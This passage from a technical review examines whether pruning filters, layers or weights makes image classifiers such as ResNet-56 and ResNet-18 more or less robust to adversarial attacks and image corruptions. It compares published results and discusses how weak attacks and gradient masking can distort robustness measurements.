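| ResNet-56 | Filters | +3.68 | +1.58 | +2.76 | +0.60 |
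| ResNet-56 | Layers | +3.20 | +1.05 | +1.06 | +0.84 |
| ResNet-56 | Both | +0.36 | −4.13 | +4.62 | −0.60 |
| MobileNetV2 | Filters | +0.64 | −0.60 | +3.35 | +0.37 |
| VGG-16 | Filters | −2.21 | −1.00 | +4.86 | +0.89 |

A gain of 3.68 points means 368 more correct answers on the 10,000 test images, too many to attribute to chance in the choice of images. Chance in training is harder to rule out, because Jordao and Pedrini give only one figure for each setting, and the 2023 comparison by Zhong and colleagues showed that accuracy under attack can vary considerably even between checkpoints of the same network.

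The gain is also small for a defense. The pruned ResNet-56 still classifies only about a quarter of the attacked images correctly. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, which was much wider, classified 56.1% correctly under FGSM at the same perturbation budget.

The other architectures support the claim less well. MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones, gained only 0.64 points under FGSM, which could be chance, and VGG-16 lost 2.21 points. Jordao and Pedrini found that the average gain across all their tests was largest for the deepest network, and they suggest that deeper networks have more surplus capacity to remove. But depth is a poor measure of surplus capacity, since VGG-16 has few layers, yet versions of it for CIFAR-10 typically have about 15 million weights, compared with 0.85 million in ResNet-56. If surplus weights made networks fragile, VGG-16 should have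 gained the most from pruning.

VGG-16 is also a problem for the regularization explanation. Its clean accuracy rose by 0.89 points, as one would expect if pruning reduced overfitting, but it became easier to attack. Jordao and Pedrini also pruned over several rounds and found that the correlation between clean accuracy and accuracy under their attacks was at most 0.31. They conclude that clean accuracy is a poor guide to robustness. The weak correlation also makes it less likely that reduced overfitting explains the gains in both clean accuracy and robustness, since the two should then rise and fall together more closely.

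### Five ways of choosing the filters

The result for ResNet-56 doesn't depend on PLS. Jordao and Pedrini repeated the experiment with four other criteria, and pruning with each of them improved accuracy under FGSM.

| Criterion | What it measures for each filter | FGSM | Occlusion | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpectedABS | Average size of its outputs | +4.29 | −0.09 | +0.51 |
| ℓ1 norm | Size of its weights | +3.75 | −0.80 | +0.38 |
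| PLS | Relation of its outputs to the class labels | +3.68 | +2.76 | +0.60 |
| HRank | Rank of its feature maps | +3.18 | +2.92 | +0.39 |
| KL divergence | Change in the network's predicted probabilities without it | +3.00 | +0.73 | +0.34 |

The gains under FGSM are too similar to show that one criterion is better than another. All five also appear to be measured against the same unpruned network, so they are not independent confirmations. If that network were unusually easy to attack, all five pruned versions would seem robust by comparison.

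HRank's gain of 3.18 points here contrasts with the loss of 20.5 points that Zhong and colleagues found with the same architecture and dataset. The most obvious difference between the studies is the amount of pruning, since Zhong and colleagues removed more than a third of the network's operations. The two teams also trained the networks differently and used different attack budgets.

Zhong and colleagues report 39.64% accuracy for their unpruned network under attack at a perturbation budget of 0.1, while Jordao and Pedrini report 21.60% for theirs at 8/255, or about 0.03. A larger budget should lower accuracy more, so the two papers may use different scales for the budget. It is therefore safe to compare only whether pruning raised or lowered accuracy in each paper.

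### Blur, contrast and occlusion

Jordao and Pedrini count several kinds of image change as adversarial attacks, but only FGSM uses the network's own weights to find the most damaging change. Their "semantic-preserving" attacks apply standard alterations such as blur and contrast changes, and their occlusion attack covers the middle of the image with a square of zeros. Both kinds of change are easy to see, and neither depends on which network will classify the image.

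These tests are useful because cameras produce blurred pictures and objects block the view. But they measure robustness to ordinary damage, and a network can have that and still be easy to fool with a small perturbation chosen against it. VGG-16 had the largest gain of any network in the occlusion test and the only loss under FGSM. Removing both filters and layers from ResNet-56 made it more robust to occlusion but less robust to blur and contrast changes, so a gain on one kind of ordinary damage doesn't imply a gain on the other.

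The paper's overall averages are therefore hard to interpret. The average gain of 2.15 points for the filter-pruned ResNet-56 combines FGSM, both kinds of visible damage and clean accuracy. The comparison with other defenses doesn't measure resistance to an attacker, because it uses ImageNet-C, a collection of ImageNet pictures with blur, noise and other ordinary damage. Filter pruning improved ResNet-50's accuracy there by 1.14 points, while the best competing defense, which trains the network to use both shape and texture, improved it by 7.50.

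### Fewer weights and the margin

Pruning individual weights provides a more mathematical argument for robustness. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, began with a two-class linear classifier whose weights are w₁ to wₙ. FGSM lowers its score for the correct class by

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

Setting some weights to zero makes this sum smaller, so the attack does less damage, but this helps only if the score on the clean image doesn't fall just as much. Sparsity has no such advantage against ℓ2 attacks. When Guo and colleagues pruned classifiers that separate handwritten 1s from 7s, the average ℓ2 perturbation that DeepFool needed fell slightly after the first round, from 2.010 to 2.001.

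For deep networks, they used an existing lower limit on the margin. Let g_y(x) be the network's score for the true class of a correctly classified image, and g_k(x) its score for another class k. Let L_k be the Lipschitz constant of the difference between these scores near x, meaning the most that the difference can change per unit change in the image. No perturbation smaller than

γ = the smallest value of (g_y(x) − g_k(x)) / L_k over all other classes k

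can then change the label, provided L_k holds over a large enough region around x.

Suppose the true class scores 4 points higher than the next-highest class and L_k is 8, which gives a guaranteed margin of 0.5. If pruning lowers L_k to 6 without changing the score gap, the guaranteed margin rises to about 0.67. If pruning also halves the gap, the margin falls to about 0.33.

Guo and colleagues proved that an upper limit on the expected value of L_k falls as a network loses more weights. Their theorem doesn't cover the lead, and it assumes that each weight is removed at random, independently of the others. Filter pruning breaks this assumption because it removes whole groups of weights together. Every filter in the next layer then loses the same feature, which could reduce the lead more than the same number of scattered zeros would. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that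 filter pruning harmed a wide ResNet more than much heavier unstructured pruning did.

One of the NeurIPS reviewers of *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (2018) also objected that the proof leaves out pooling, the step that shrinks feature maps in many networks, and that the experiments don't show the two bounds the paper derives. The reviewer found it hard to reconcile the theorem with the sharp loss of robustness that Guo and colleagues observed after heavy pruning. A shrinking lead could explain that loss, but then the theorem alone can't predict whether pruning will help.

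The experiments are better evidence than the theorem. Guo and colleagues trained ten copies of ResNet-32 and ten of a VGG-like network on CIFAR-10, then repeatedly removed the smallest weights and retrained the networks. They attacked the networks with FGSM, a randomized version of FGSM, DeepFool and the stronger method of Carlini and Wagner, which searches for small perturbations by optimization. Robustness increased with sparsity up to a point and then fell, sometimes before accuracy on clean images did. Each pruned network had also been trained for longer than the original, which may explain some of the increase in robustness.

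They also tested a small MNIST network with 98.2% of its weights removed. It was more accurate under FGSM than the unpruned version (38.2% compared with 26.6%), but DeepFool needed a smaller average perturbation to fool it (1.11 compared with 1.39). An FGSM test alone would have made the pruned network look more robust. The two attacks use different norms, which may explain part of the disagreement, and this network was far sparser than Jordao and Pedrini's ResNet-56. Still, Jordao and Pedrini's evidence of resistance to adversarial perturbations comes entirely from FGSM, and a network can resist a single gradient step without having larger margins.

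### Tests from 2024 to 2026

Recent work offers some support for the idea that pruning helps, but little of it concerns mild filter pruning. In *Robustness as Architecture*, Meleshin, Chistyakova and colleagues (2025) took up Jordao and Pedrini's suggestion for networks that score the visual quality of images, some of them built on ResNets. They settled on a similar pruning ratio, removing 10% of the weights, and found that pruning alone did not significantly improve robustness. It also made the scores agree less well with human judgments, and in some networks further training didn't fully repair this. This task differs from classification because the attacker tries to raise a score instead of changing a label. The researchers also fine-tuned for only 5 epochs, compared with 200 for ResNet-56, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit that depends on long retraining.

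*Layer Pruning with Consensus* (2024) reports that, after one round of pruning, its method's result under FGSM is 1.48 points better than Jordao and Pedrini's. But the method removes whole layers rather than filters, and its FGSM budget is 16/255, twice theirs. Unless the older networks were retested at the larger budget, the two results aren't directly comparable.

The largest gains come from unstructured pruning. In *Domain-Aware Pruning*, Sazdar, Tavassolipour and Hosseini (2026) trained networks on images in several styles, such as photographs and cartoons, to recognise the same objects in a new style. Their method favours keeping weights that training on the different styles moves in the same direction. It removed 80% of the weights and left the values of the others unchanged. On one dataset, accuracy on the familiar styles under ten-step PGD at a budget of 2/255 rose from 35.5% to 69.3%.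 At 8/255, accuracy rose only from 5.7% to 12.4% on the familiar styles and fell slightly on the new style, from 4.4% to 4.1%.

This evidence has two advantages over the ResNet-56 experiment. PGD is a stronger attack than FGSM, and there was no fine-tuning that could account for the gain. However, Sazdar and colleagues didn't attack networks pruned by other criteria, so the improvement may come from which weights they removed rather than from having fewer weights. They leave the extension to whole filters for future work.

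In *Pruning Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Nascimento, Pons and colleagues (2025), including Jordao, removed very large numbers of filters, along with layers, from residual networks. They report that ResNet-110 became 2.5% more robust to FGSM at a compression level of 91%. This result goes well beyond the 2021 claim and is hard to reconcile with the losses that Zhong and colleagues found in 24 of 25 heavily pruned networks. The results may differ because removing layers has a different effect from narrowing them, or because Nascimento and colleagues fine-tuned after every round of pruning. They tested only FGSM, so the gain may not hold against a stronger attack.

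Jordao and Pedrini's main result is for a network that lost a tenth of its filters, so it doesn't show what happens when a network loses half. Both sides could be right about the networks they tested if light pruning improves robustness and heavy pruning reduces it. Checking this requires pruning the same network by increasing amounts and attacking it at each stage, as Merkle and colleagues did for compression rates from 1 to 64.

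## The view that the effect depends on how much is removed

Many researchers expect light pruning to leave a network about as robust as before and heavy pruning to make it fragile. Guo and colleagues described this pattern in 2018 for networks pruned by removing individual weights. In 2026, Dangarikar and Merkel summarised earlier studies similarly, saying that pruning can help up to a point but makes the network more vulnerable beyond a critical rate. This pattern would reconcile the robustness gains that Jordao and Pedrini found with the losses that Zhong and colleagues found.

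The results for L1Norm-B, one of the methods that Zhong and colleagues tested, fit this view. It slightly raised the accuracy of ResNet-56 under FGSM at the lighter pruning ratio and lowered it by several points at the heavier one. Two pruned versions can't show where the decline begins, but Merkle and colleagues tested many more.

### Halving a network six times

Merkle and colleagues tested ResNet-8 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on Imagenette, a selection of ten classes from ImageNet. They also tested two networks without shortcuts, one on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10. They tested each network unpruned (a compression rate of 1) and at compression rates of 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. They computed new attacks on each pruned version, as an attacker with full access to it would. They averaged the results of every experiment over five runs with different random starting weights.

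They used nine pruning methods, which combine three things to remove (individual weights, kernels or whole filters) with three ways of choosing them. The methods removed the smallest in each layer ("local magnitude"), the smallest in the whole network ("global magnitude") or a random selection from each layer. Random pruning is a check on the other two, because if it does just as well, the size of the weights is a poor guide to what to remove.

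The compression rates are harder to interpret for filters than for individual weights, because Merkle and colleagues don't say whether they count as removed the kernels in the next layer that become useless. A rate of 4 means that a typical layer has lost about half its filters if they do count them, and three-quarters if they don't.

### Attacks in three norms

For the ℓ∞ norm, Merkle and colleagues used PGD with 40 steps and a random starting point. Their perturbation budgets for ResNet-18 ranged from 0.125/255 to 1/255, far below the usual 8/255. Such small budgets suit networks with standard training, which have almost no accuracy at 8/255.

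For the ℓ2 norm, they used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. In its untargeted form, where any wrong label will do, it solves

minimise over δ: ‖δ‖₂² + c · max(g(x + δ), 0)

Here g is the logit gap, the network's score for the true class minus its highest score for any other class. While the gap is positive, the second term pushes the image toward a wrong label. Once the gap reaches zero, that term vanishes, leaving only the size of the perturbation to minimize. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. The attack tries different values of c, in this case over nine rounds of up to 5,000 steps each.

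The third attack, by Brendel and Bethge, starts with a different picture that the network puts in another class and moves it toward the original, keeping it on or near the decision boundary, where the logit gap is zero. At each step, it uses the gradient of the gap to work out which way the boundary runs, then finds the short move that brings the picture closest to the original without leaving the boundary or the valid range of colours. Merkle and colleagues used the version for the ℓ0 "norm", which counts how many pixels differ. Their budgets for ResNet-18 ranged from 20 to 170 pixels.

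PGD must run separately for each perturbation budget. The other two attacks return the smallest successful perturbation they can find for each image, so one run of each gives accuracy under attack at every budget.

### What happened to ResNet-18

Even without an attack, heavy filter pruning did a great deal of damage. These are the clean accuracies for the three filter-pruning methods:

| Filters removed | Rate 1 | Rate 2 | Rate 4 | Rate 8 | Rate 16 | Rate 32 | Rate 64 |
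|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest in each layer | 85.79% | 86.66% | 84.14% | 80.38% | 76.91% | 58.88% | 42.38% |
| Smallest in the network | 85.37% | 86.37% | 83.96% | 79.55% | 66.62% | 50.76% | 37.92% |
| Random in each layer | 86.31% | 86.26% | 86.02% | 83.95% | 80.35% | 75.44% | 61.51% |

Random pruning gave the highest clean accuracy at rates of 4 and above. Li and colleagues found the opposite in most layers of VGG-16. Merkle and colleagues retrained the network after each round, which may have made the choice of filters less important.

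Under PGD, accuracy stayed roughly level at moderate compression rates, with small gains or losses depending on the pruning method. Heavier pruning reduced accuracy considerably at every perturbation budget. The Brendel–Bethge attack gave similar results. Merkle and colleagues show these filter-pruning results only as curves, so the exact compression rate at which accuracy began to fall is unavailable. They report the same patterns for ResNet-8 and the two networks without shortcuts.

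The results were different under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which filter-pruned networks withstood better than networks pruned in other ways and often better than unpruned ones, even at high compression rates. Removing the smallest filters worked best at moderate rates, and removing random filters worked best at high rates. Merkle and colleagues call the improvement intriguing and say it needs more research.

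However, the Carlini–Wagner attack may not have found the smallest perturbations. Under PGD at 1/255, one of the unpruned ResNet-18 networks classified 34.8% of images correctly. At the usual input size of 224 × 224 pixels, an image has 150,528 colour values, so those PGD perturbations had an ℓ2 norm of at most √150,528 / 255, or about 1.5. An ℓ2 budget of 10 allows all of these perturbations, so a perfect ℓ2 attack with that budget would have reduced accuracy to 34.8% or lower, but the same network scored 61.9% under the Carlini–Wagner attack.

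The ℓ2 and PGD budgets may use different scales, which would remove the contradiction. If they use the same scale, the Carlini–Wagner attack missed perturbations for more than a quarter of the images, and filter pruning might have made the attack's search harder without making the margins larger.

Merkle and colleagues suggest that mild pruning could make a network more robust by removing "blind spots", behaviour that training barely shaped because few training images resemble the inputs that trigger it. The least important weights may contribute disproportionately to this behaviour, so mild pruning would remove more of it than of the network's useful behaviour. Merkle and colleagues offer this as an intuition and don't test it.

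### Exact figures for unstructured pruning

Merkle and colleagues give exact figures under attack for one method, unstructured pruning, which removes the smallest individual weights across the whole network. The following results are for ResNet-18, and filter pruning could behave differently.

| Test | Rate 1 | Rate 2 | Rate 4 | Rate 8 | Rate 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 85.57% | 86.21% | 86.58% | 86.82% | 86.01% |
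| PGD, ε = 0.125/255 | 74.61% | 75.00% | 75.23% | 74.61% | 72.19% |
| PGD, ε = 0.25/255 | 68.52% | 69.53% | 69.53% | 67.89% | 62.66% |
| PGD, ε = 0.5/255 | 55.23% | 56.88% | 56.25% | 52.42% | 42.81% |
| PGD, ε = 1/255 | 34.77% | 37.73% | 34.69% | 25.78% | 15.78% |

At the largest budget, accuracy under attack rose slightly at a rate of 2, returned to its starting level at 4 and had more than halved by 16. (The gain at a rate of 2 is 2.96 points by subtraction, but the paper reports 2.50, so one of the figures must be wrong.) Clean accuracy stayed above its starting level throughout, even with 94% of the weights removed, so tests on clean images alone would not have revealed the harm.

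The turning point depends on the size of the perturbations. At a compression rate of 8, the network had lost 9 points at the largest perturbation budget but nothing at the smallest. A critical compression rate therefore means little without the attack and its budget.

Merkle and colleagues call rates of 2 and 4 "sweet spots" because accuracy under the three attacks never fell by more than 2.89 points and sometimes rose by up to 3.36. The absence of large losses is fairly convincing, since it holds for all three attacks at four budgets each. The gains are less convincing because Merkle and colleagues attacked only 256 images for ResNet-18 and picked out this combination after seeing the results for nine methods, some of which would look good by chance.

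Each pruned network had another round of training, which may also explain part of the gains at low rates. Clean accuracy rose at a rate of 2 with eight of the nine methods. It rose by about two points even when individual weights were removed at random, so a careful choice of weights can't explain that increase.

### Lost accuracy and added fragility

A pruned network can do worse under attack because it has become easier to fool or because it misclassifies more images even without an attack. At a rate of 64, the ResNet-18 that had lost the smallest filters in each layer had half its original clean accuracy. If an attack still fooled the same share of the images that the network classified correctly, accuracy under attack would also halve, even though the network had become no more fragile.

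One way to separate the two effects is to divide:

retained share = accuracy under attack / clean accuracy

This ratio is approximately the share of correctly classified images that stay correct under attack. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* reports it alongside accuracy under attack to show that its more compressible networks don't do worse merely because they are less accurate without an attack.

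For the unstructured ResNet-18 above, the retained share under PGD at 1/255 is 40.6% before pruning, 43.8% at a rate of 2, 40.1% at 4, 29.7% at 8 and 18.3% at 16. These ratios are approximate because the clean accuracies seem to come from a larger set of images than the 256 attacked ones. Heavy pruning still clearly made this network more fragile, because the retained share fell without any loss of clean accuracy.

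By the same reasoning, the Carlini–Wagner result for filter pruning is harder to dismiss as a side effect of accuracy. Where a filter-pruned network was more accurate than the original under attack but less accurate on clean images, its retained share must have risen by even more than its accuracy under attack.

However, the ratio can make a bad network look good. A network that gives every image the same label has a retained share of 100%, because no perturbation can change its answer. *AERIAL* (2026), a study of networks that classify brain signals, removed 70% of one network's weights, and clean accuracy fell to 25.96%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four classes. The study treated this network as over-compressed and didn't count its results as evidence of robustness.

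The problem can also arise when accuracy is well above chance. In the ImageNet tests by Zhong and colleagues, the unpruned ResNet-50 had a retained share of 37.7% under FGSM at ε = 0.01. The network pruned with SFP had a higher share, 44.1%, but was less accurate on both clean and attacked images, so the higher share is no reason to prefer it. The images it still classified correctly were probably mostly easy ones, which lie far from a decision boundary.

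A better comparison uses only the images that both networks classify correctly. Suppose that the original network gets 860 of 1,000 test images right and keeps 344 of them under attack, while the pruned network gets 770 right and keeps 308. Both have a retained share of 40%, which suggests that pruning added no fragility. Suppose also that both networks classify 750 of the same images correctly, and that under attack the original keeps 335 of these and the pruned network 303. On these shared images, the original retains 44.7% and the pruned network 40.4%, so pruning did make the network easier to fool. The overall retained shares were equal because most of the images that the pruned network could no longer classify were ones that the original lost under attack.

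This comparison requires each network's result on each image, not just overall accuracies. It also leaves out the hardest images, so it is best to report it with clean accuracy. Merkle and colleagues instead divide the number of correct answers under attack by the total number of test images, which combines lost accuracy with added fragility. For their filter-pruned networks, combining the two matters little at a rate of 2 but a great deal at 16 and above.

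### How much pruning noisy images allow

Ordinary damage to images provides a related test of how pruning scales. Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021), in *Lost in Pruning*, asked how much of a network they could remove before it did noticeably worse than the original on a given kind of image. They call this amount the prune potential:

P(D) = the largest share of parameters removed such that error on D rises by at most 0.5 points

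where D is a type of test image, such as clean or blurred pictures. None of their tests is adversarial. They added random noise, or applied standard corruptions such as fog, blur and JPEG compression, without searching for the change that would do most harm to a particular network.

They pruned and retrained networks repeatedly, using the full original training schedule each time. One of their filter-pruning methods removes the filters with the smallest ℓ1 norm, at the same ratio in every layer. It gave these prune potentials:

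| Network | Clean images | Corrupted images, average |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 65.0% | 55.3% |
| Wide ResNet-16-8, CIFAR-10 | 86.2% | 75.7% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 85.4% | 66.3% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 13.7% | 13.5% |

All three CIFAR-10 networks tolerated less pruning on corrupted images than on clean ones. For ResNet-20, the average difference was only slightly larger than the variation between repeated runs, which had standard deviations of 6.7 and 4.8 points. Tolerance also varied widely between corruptions. ResNet-20 tolerated about as much pruning on JPEG-compressed images as on clean ones, but almost none under some kinds of noise. As Liebenwein and colleagues increased the random noise, its prune potential fell quickly to zero, although people could still recognise the pictures easily.

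On ImageNet, ResNet-18 could lose only 13.7% of its parameters before clean accuracy fell, compared with 86.2% for the wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. Removing half of the parameters would be light pruning for the wide network but heavy pruning for ResNet-18, so a threshold found on CIFAR-10 can't be assumed to apply to ImageNet.

Measuring pruning relative to how much a network can lose before its clean accuracy drops may not solve this. The wide ResNet that Wang and colleagues pruned in 2018 was near that limit for clean images but apparently well past the limit for attacked ones.

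Liebenwein and colleagues also separated lost accuracy from added fragility, using subtraction instead of a ratio. They measured the increase in each network's error under corruption, then subtracted the original network's increase from the pruned network's. If corruption raises the original's error from 8% to 20% and the pruned network's from 10% to 24%, the increases are 12 and 14 points, so pruning has added 2 points of fragility. For ResNet-20, the added fragility reached about 3 points after filter pruning and 2 after unstructured pruning. Both the added fragility and the variation between runs tended to grow with the pruning ratio.

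Including some of the corruptions in training and retraining restored much of the prune potential, even on corruptions the network had not trained on. Liebenwein and colleagues conclude that the pruned networks still have enough capacity for the harder images but need more help from training to use it. Because the training corruptions resembled the test corruptions, they caution that the benefit may be smaller for very different changes, including adversarial ones.

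These results don't measure resistance to attacks, but they make it more plausible that clean accuracy is the last aspect of performance to decline as pruning increases.

### Is there a critical ratio?

Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner reach a similar conclusion about adversarial attacks in their 2023 review, *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness*. They found fairly consistent evidence that once compression passes a critical ratio, robustness falls before clean accuracy does. Some researchers they cite argue that this happens because a network needs more capacity to resist attacks than to classify clean images.

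The unstructured pruning results for ResNet-18 follow this order closely, but it is less clear that filter pruning does. In Merkle and colleagues' experiments, removing the smallest filters had already lowered clean accuracy by more than a percentage point at a rate of 4, so robustness and accuracy may start to fall at similar levels of pruning. The review doesn't cover those experiments. Five of the eight pruning studies in its main table combine pruning with adversarial training, so its general rule is based only partly on networks like the ones at issue here.

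According to the review, the answer also depends on what the pruned network is compared with. In two of the studies that used adversarial training, pruned networks were much more robust than networks of similar size that were small from the start. A pruned network can therefore be more fragile than the original and still be the better choice for a device that has no room for the original.

Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number*, offer a mathematical reason for a turning point. They accept the argument of Guo and colleagues that removing weights tends to lower a network's Lipschitz constant, which should help. But they add a second quantity, the condition number of a layer's weight matrix W:

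κ(W) = σ_max / σ_min

Here σ_max is the most that the matrix stretches any input of length 1, and σ_min is the least. The condition number limits how much a relative change in the input can grow:

‖δy‖ / ‖y‖ ≤ κ(W) · ‖δx‖ / ‖x‖

where x and y are the layer's input and output, and δx and δy are the changes in them.

Feng and colleagues argue that moderate pruning helps by lowering the Lipschitz constant, while extreme pruning can leave whole rows or columns of zeros and make the condition number grow without limit. A matrix that doubles inputs in one direction and leaves those in another unchanged has a condition number of 2. If pruning shrinks the stretch in the second direction from 1 to 0.01, the condition number rises to 200, even though the matrix still stretches nothing more than twofold. Images whose useful information lies in the second direction then have a signal a hundred times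 weaker, so a small perturbation in the first direction can overwhelm it.

This account explains how both effects could occur in one network, but it doesn't predict where the turning point lies. The inequality gives only an upper limit, so a network with a large condition number can be fragile but isn't necessarily. The supporting experiments also focus on adversarially trained networks with 90% or 95% of their individual weights removed.

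The argument applies only partly to filter pruning, which deletes rows instead of filling them with zeros. If each row of the matrix holds one filter's weights, the matrix normally has more columns than rows, and in that case deleting a row can't increase its condition number. But deleting a filter also removes columns from the next layer's matrix, which can increase that matrix's condition number. Retraining afterwards may change both matrices.

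More recent tests on residual networks don't show a common threshold either. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Compressed Deep Learning Models* found little change after removing 10% to 50% of filters, but it used attacks computed on the original network. In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 lost clean accuracy and accuracy under attack as more filters were removed. Nascimento and colleagues' heavily pruned ResNet-110 did slightly better under FGSM, so it may be an exception to the overall pattern.

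## Can the reported attacks show a real difference?

Accuracy under attack depends partly on the network and partly on how well the attack searches. If A is the accuracy that a study reports at some perturbation budget, then

A = R + M

R is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. M is the share that it classifies correctly without perturbation but would misclassify under some allowed perturbation that the attack failed to find. Only R measures robustness. The stronger the attack, the smaller M is. With a weak attack, pruning can appear to improve or reduce robustness just by making these perturbations harder or easier to find.

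### What a single step misses

FGSM takes a single step, so it can't change direction if the gradient at the original image is misleading. It can also overshoot. Suppose a network misclassifies images between 3/255 and 6/255 away in the direction of the step, but classifies closer and farther ones correctly. FGSM with a budget of 8/255 steps past the whole region, while PGD with small steps can stop inside it.

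Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, advise researchers never to use FGSM as their only attack. They note that its inventors wanted to demonstrate how linear neural networks are, not to measure robustness. FGSM can greatly overstate robustness. At a budget of 0.3, an unpruned MNIST network that Wang and colleagues trained against FGSM classified 84.7% of images correctly under FGSM but 0.5% under PGD.

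Their wide ResNet with standard training shows a similar gap. Filter pruning lowered its accuracy under FGSM at the largest budget by 20.7 points, but its accuracy under PGD was only 0.5% before pruning and 0.0% after. R was therefore at most 0.5% before pruning and practically zero after, so at least 20.2 of the 20.7 points came from a change in M. This holds whether FGSM's largest budget was 8/255 or the 0.3 in the table, since either allows every perturbation that PGD found within 8/255. Almost every image already had a perturbation within the budget that would fool the original network, and pruning made such perturbations much easier to find in one step.

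That change would matter to anyone facing an attacker who uses only FGSM, but it doesn't show that the margins shrank. They may have shrunk as well, and the FGSM results at the two smaller budgets may partly reflect this. Wang and colleagues don't report PGD results at smaller budgets, which could have settled the question.

Most of Jordao and Pedrini's gain for ResNet-56 may also be in M, because they used FGSM at 8/255, and a standard ResNet probably keeps almost no accuracy under full PGD at that budget.

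The size of the FGSM step also matters when reading the 2023 comparison by Zhong and colleagues. The big losses on ResNet-56 occurred at ε = 0.1, which is about 25/255. At ε = 0.01, the losses were much smaller:

| ResNet-56, change from unpruned (points) | FGSM, ε = 0.01 | FGSM, ε = 0.1 | PGD, ε = 8/255, three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | −0.4 | −10.4 | −4.7 |
| NPPM | −0.3 | −10.6 | −5.5 |
| LRF | −1.7 | −14.1 | −7.7 |

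FGSM relies on the gradient at the original image, which is less accurate for images farther away, so these networks look most fragile at the budget where FGSM is least reliable. Still, they did worse after pruning in all three tests, which makes some real loss of robustness more likely.

### Saturated outputs and masked gradients

PGD can fail too, because it also relies on the gradient. A network's gradients can stop being useful to an attacker even though perturbations that fool the network still exist, a problem researchers call gradient masking. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) lists vanishing gradients and activation functions with sudden jumps as features of defenses that can cause this. Pruning doesn't add jumps, but gradients can vanish in an ordinary network that is very confident.

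Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, explain how. The usual loss for classifiers is the cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the network gives to the true class y. If z_i is the network's score for class i and p_i is its probability, the gradient with respect to the image is

∇ₓL = (p_y − 1) ∇ₓz_y + the sum of p_i ∇ₓz_i over all other classes i

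When p_y is close to 1, every other probability is close to 0, so all the terms in the gradient are also close to 0. FGSM and PGD use only the gradient's sign, so a small gradient is a problem only when the computer rounds it to zero, which has no sign.

Suppose there are two classes and the true one scores 4 points higher than the other. The other class then has a probability of about 1.8%. Multiplying both scores by 100 changes none of the network's decisions, but it raises the lead to 400 points and lowers the other class's probability to about 10⁻¹⁷⁴, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient is then zero too, so the attack returns the image unchanged.

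Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a CIFAR-10 network that another team had published as robust. Almost every entry of its gradient was zero, and PGD hardly worked. Dividing the network's scores by a constant made the same attack much more effective. In their main tests, which did not rescale the scores, an improved version of PGD using cross-entropy lowered the network's accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67%, while four attacks together lowered it to 40.22%. Another network's accuracy was 89.48% under the cross-entropy attack and 0.00% under the four together.

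During fine-tuning, the loss keeps falling as a network becomes more confident on training images it already classifies correctly, so a pruned network that has had 200 or 300 more epochs may have more saturated outputs than the original. Its accuracy under FGSM or PGD could then rise without any change in its margins. Dividing both networks' scores by the same few constants and repeating the attack would test this with little compute.

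Merkle and colleagues state that gradient masking is "not an issue in the pruning setting", but don't report testing this. Their other two attacks are less susceptible to masking because they use the logit gap, whose gradient doesn't vanish when the probabilities saturate. Under one of these, the Brendel–Bethge attack, robustness changed with pruning in much the same way as under PGD, so masking probably doesn't explain their PGD results.

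### When every network scores zero

A stronger attack makes M smaller, but at the usual budget it also reduces the accuracy of standard networks to almost zero. Under PGD, the MNIST network in the 2018 study had 0.3% accuracy before pruning and 0.0% after either kind of pruning, so, as with the wide ResNet, there was almost no room for a further drop. If most margins in the original network are around 2/255 and pruning halves them, accuracy at 8/255 is about zero both before and after pruning.

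With accuracy this close to zero, a further loss would be hard to see, but a large gain would still be visible. Neither of the two pruned wide ResNets scored well above 0.5% under PGD, so pruning did not defend this network against PGD at that budget.

Percentage-point differences also shrink when an attack leaves accuracy close to zero. On ImageNet, Zhong and colleagues ran PGD for three steps of 1/255 within a budget of 4/255, which left the unpruned ResNet-50 with 9.27% accuracy. Pruning with OTOv2 lowered this to 5.26%, a loss of 4 points, compared with almost 8 points under FGSM at ε = 0.01. But the PGD loss was proportionally larger, at 43% of the unpruned model's accuracy under the same attack, compared with 27% for FGSM.

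The remedy is to use smaller budgets with the same strong attack, as Merkle and colleagues did. They chose budgets so that the weakest attack would barely affect the unpruned network and the strongest would fool it on more than half of the images. Pruning could then still raise or lower the attack's success rate.

### Three steps of 2/255

The unpruned ResNet-56 in the 2023 comparison kept 42.58% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, which is high enough that a floor effect would not hide a difference. This is surprisingly high for a network with standard training, and the attack's settings partly explain it. The table compares the attack settings of the three studies. For Wang and colleagues, it lists the settings of the attack used in their CIFAR-10 training, which they presumably also used for testing.

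| Study | Steps | Step size | Budget | Total length of steps | Unpruned accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues, ResNet-56 | 3 | 2/255 | 8/255 | 0.75 × budget | 42.58% |
| Wang and colleagues, wide ResNet | 7 | 2/255 | 8/255 | 1.75 × budget | 0.5% |
| Merkle and colleagues, ResNet-18 | 40 | 1/30 of the budget | up to 1/255 | 1.33 × budget | 34.77% at 1/255 |

Three steps of 2/255 from the original image can move a colour value by at most 6/255, so the attack can't use the last quarter of its budget. A value moves that far only if its gradient has the same sign at all three steps. If the sign changes once, the value ends up 2/255 from where it began. PGD's advantage over FGSM is that it can change direction between steps, but with so few steps, each change greatly reduces how far the value can move.

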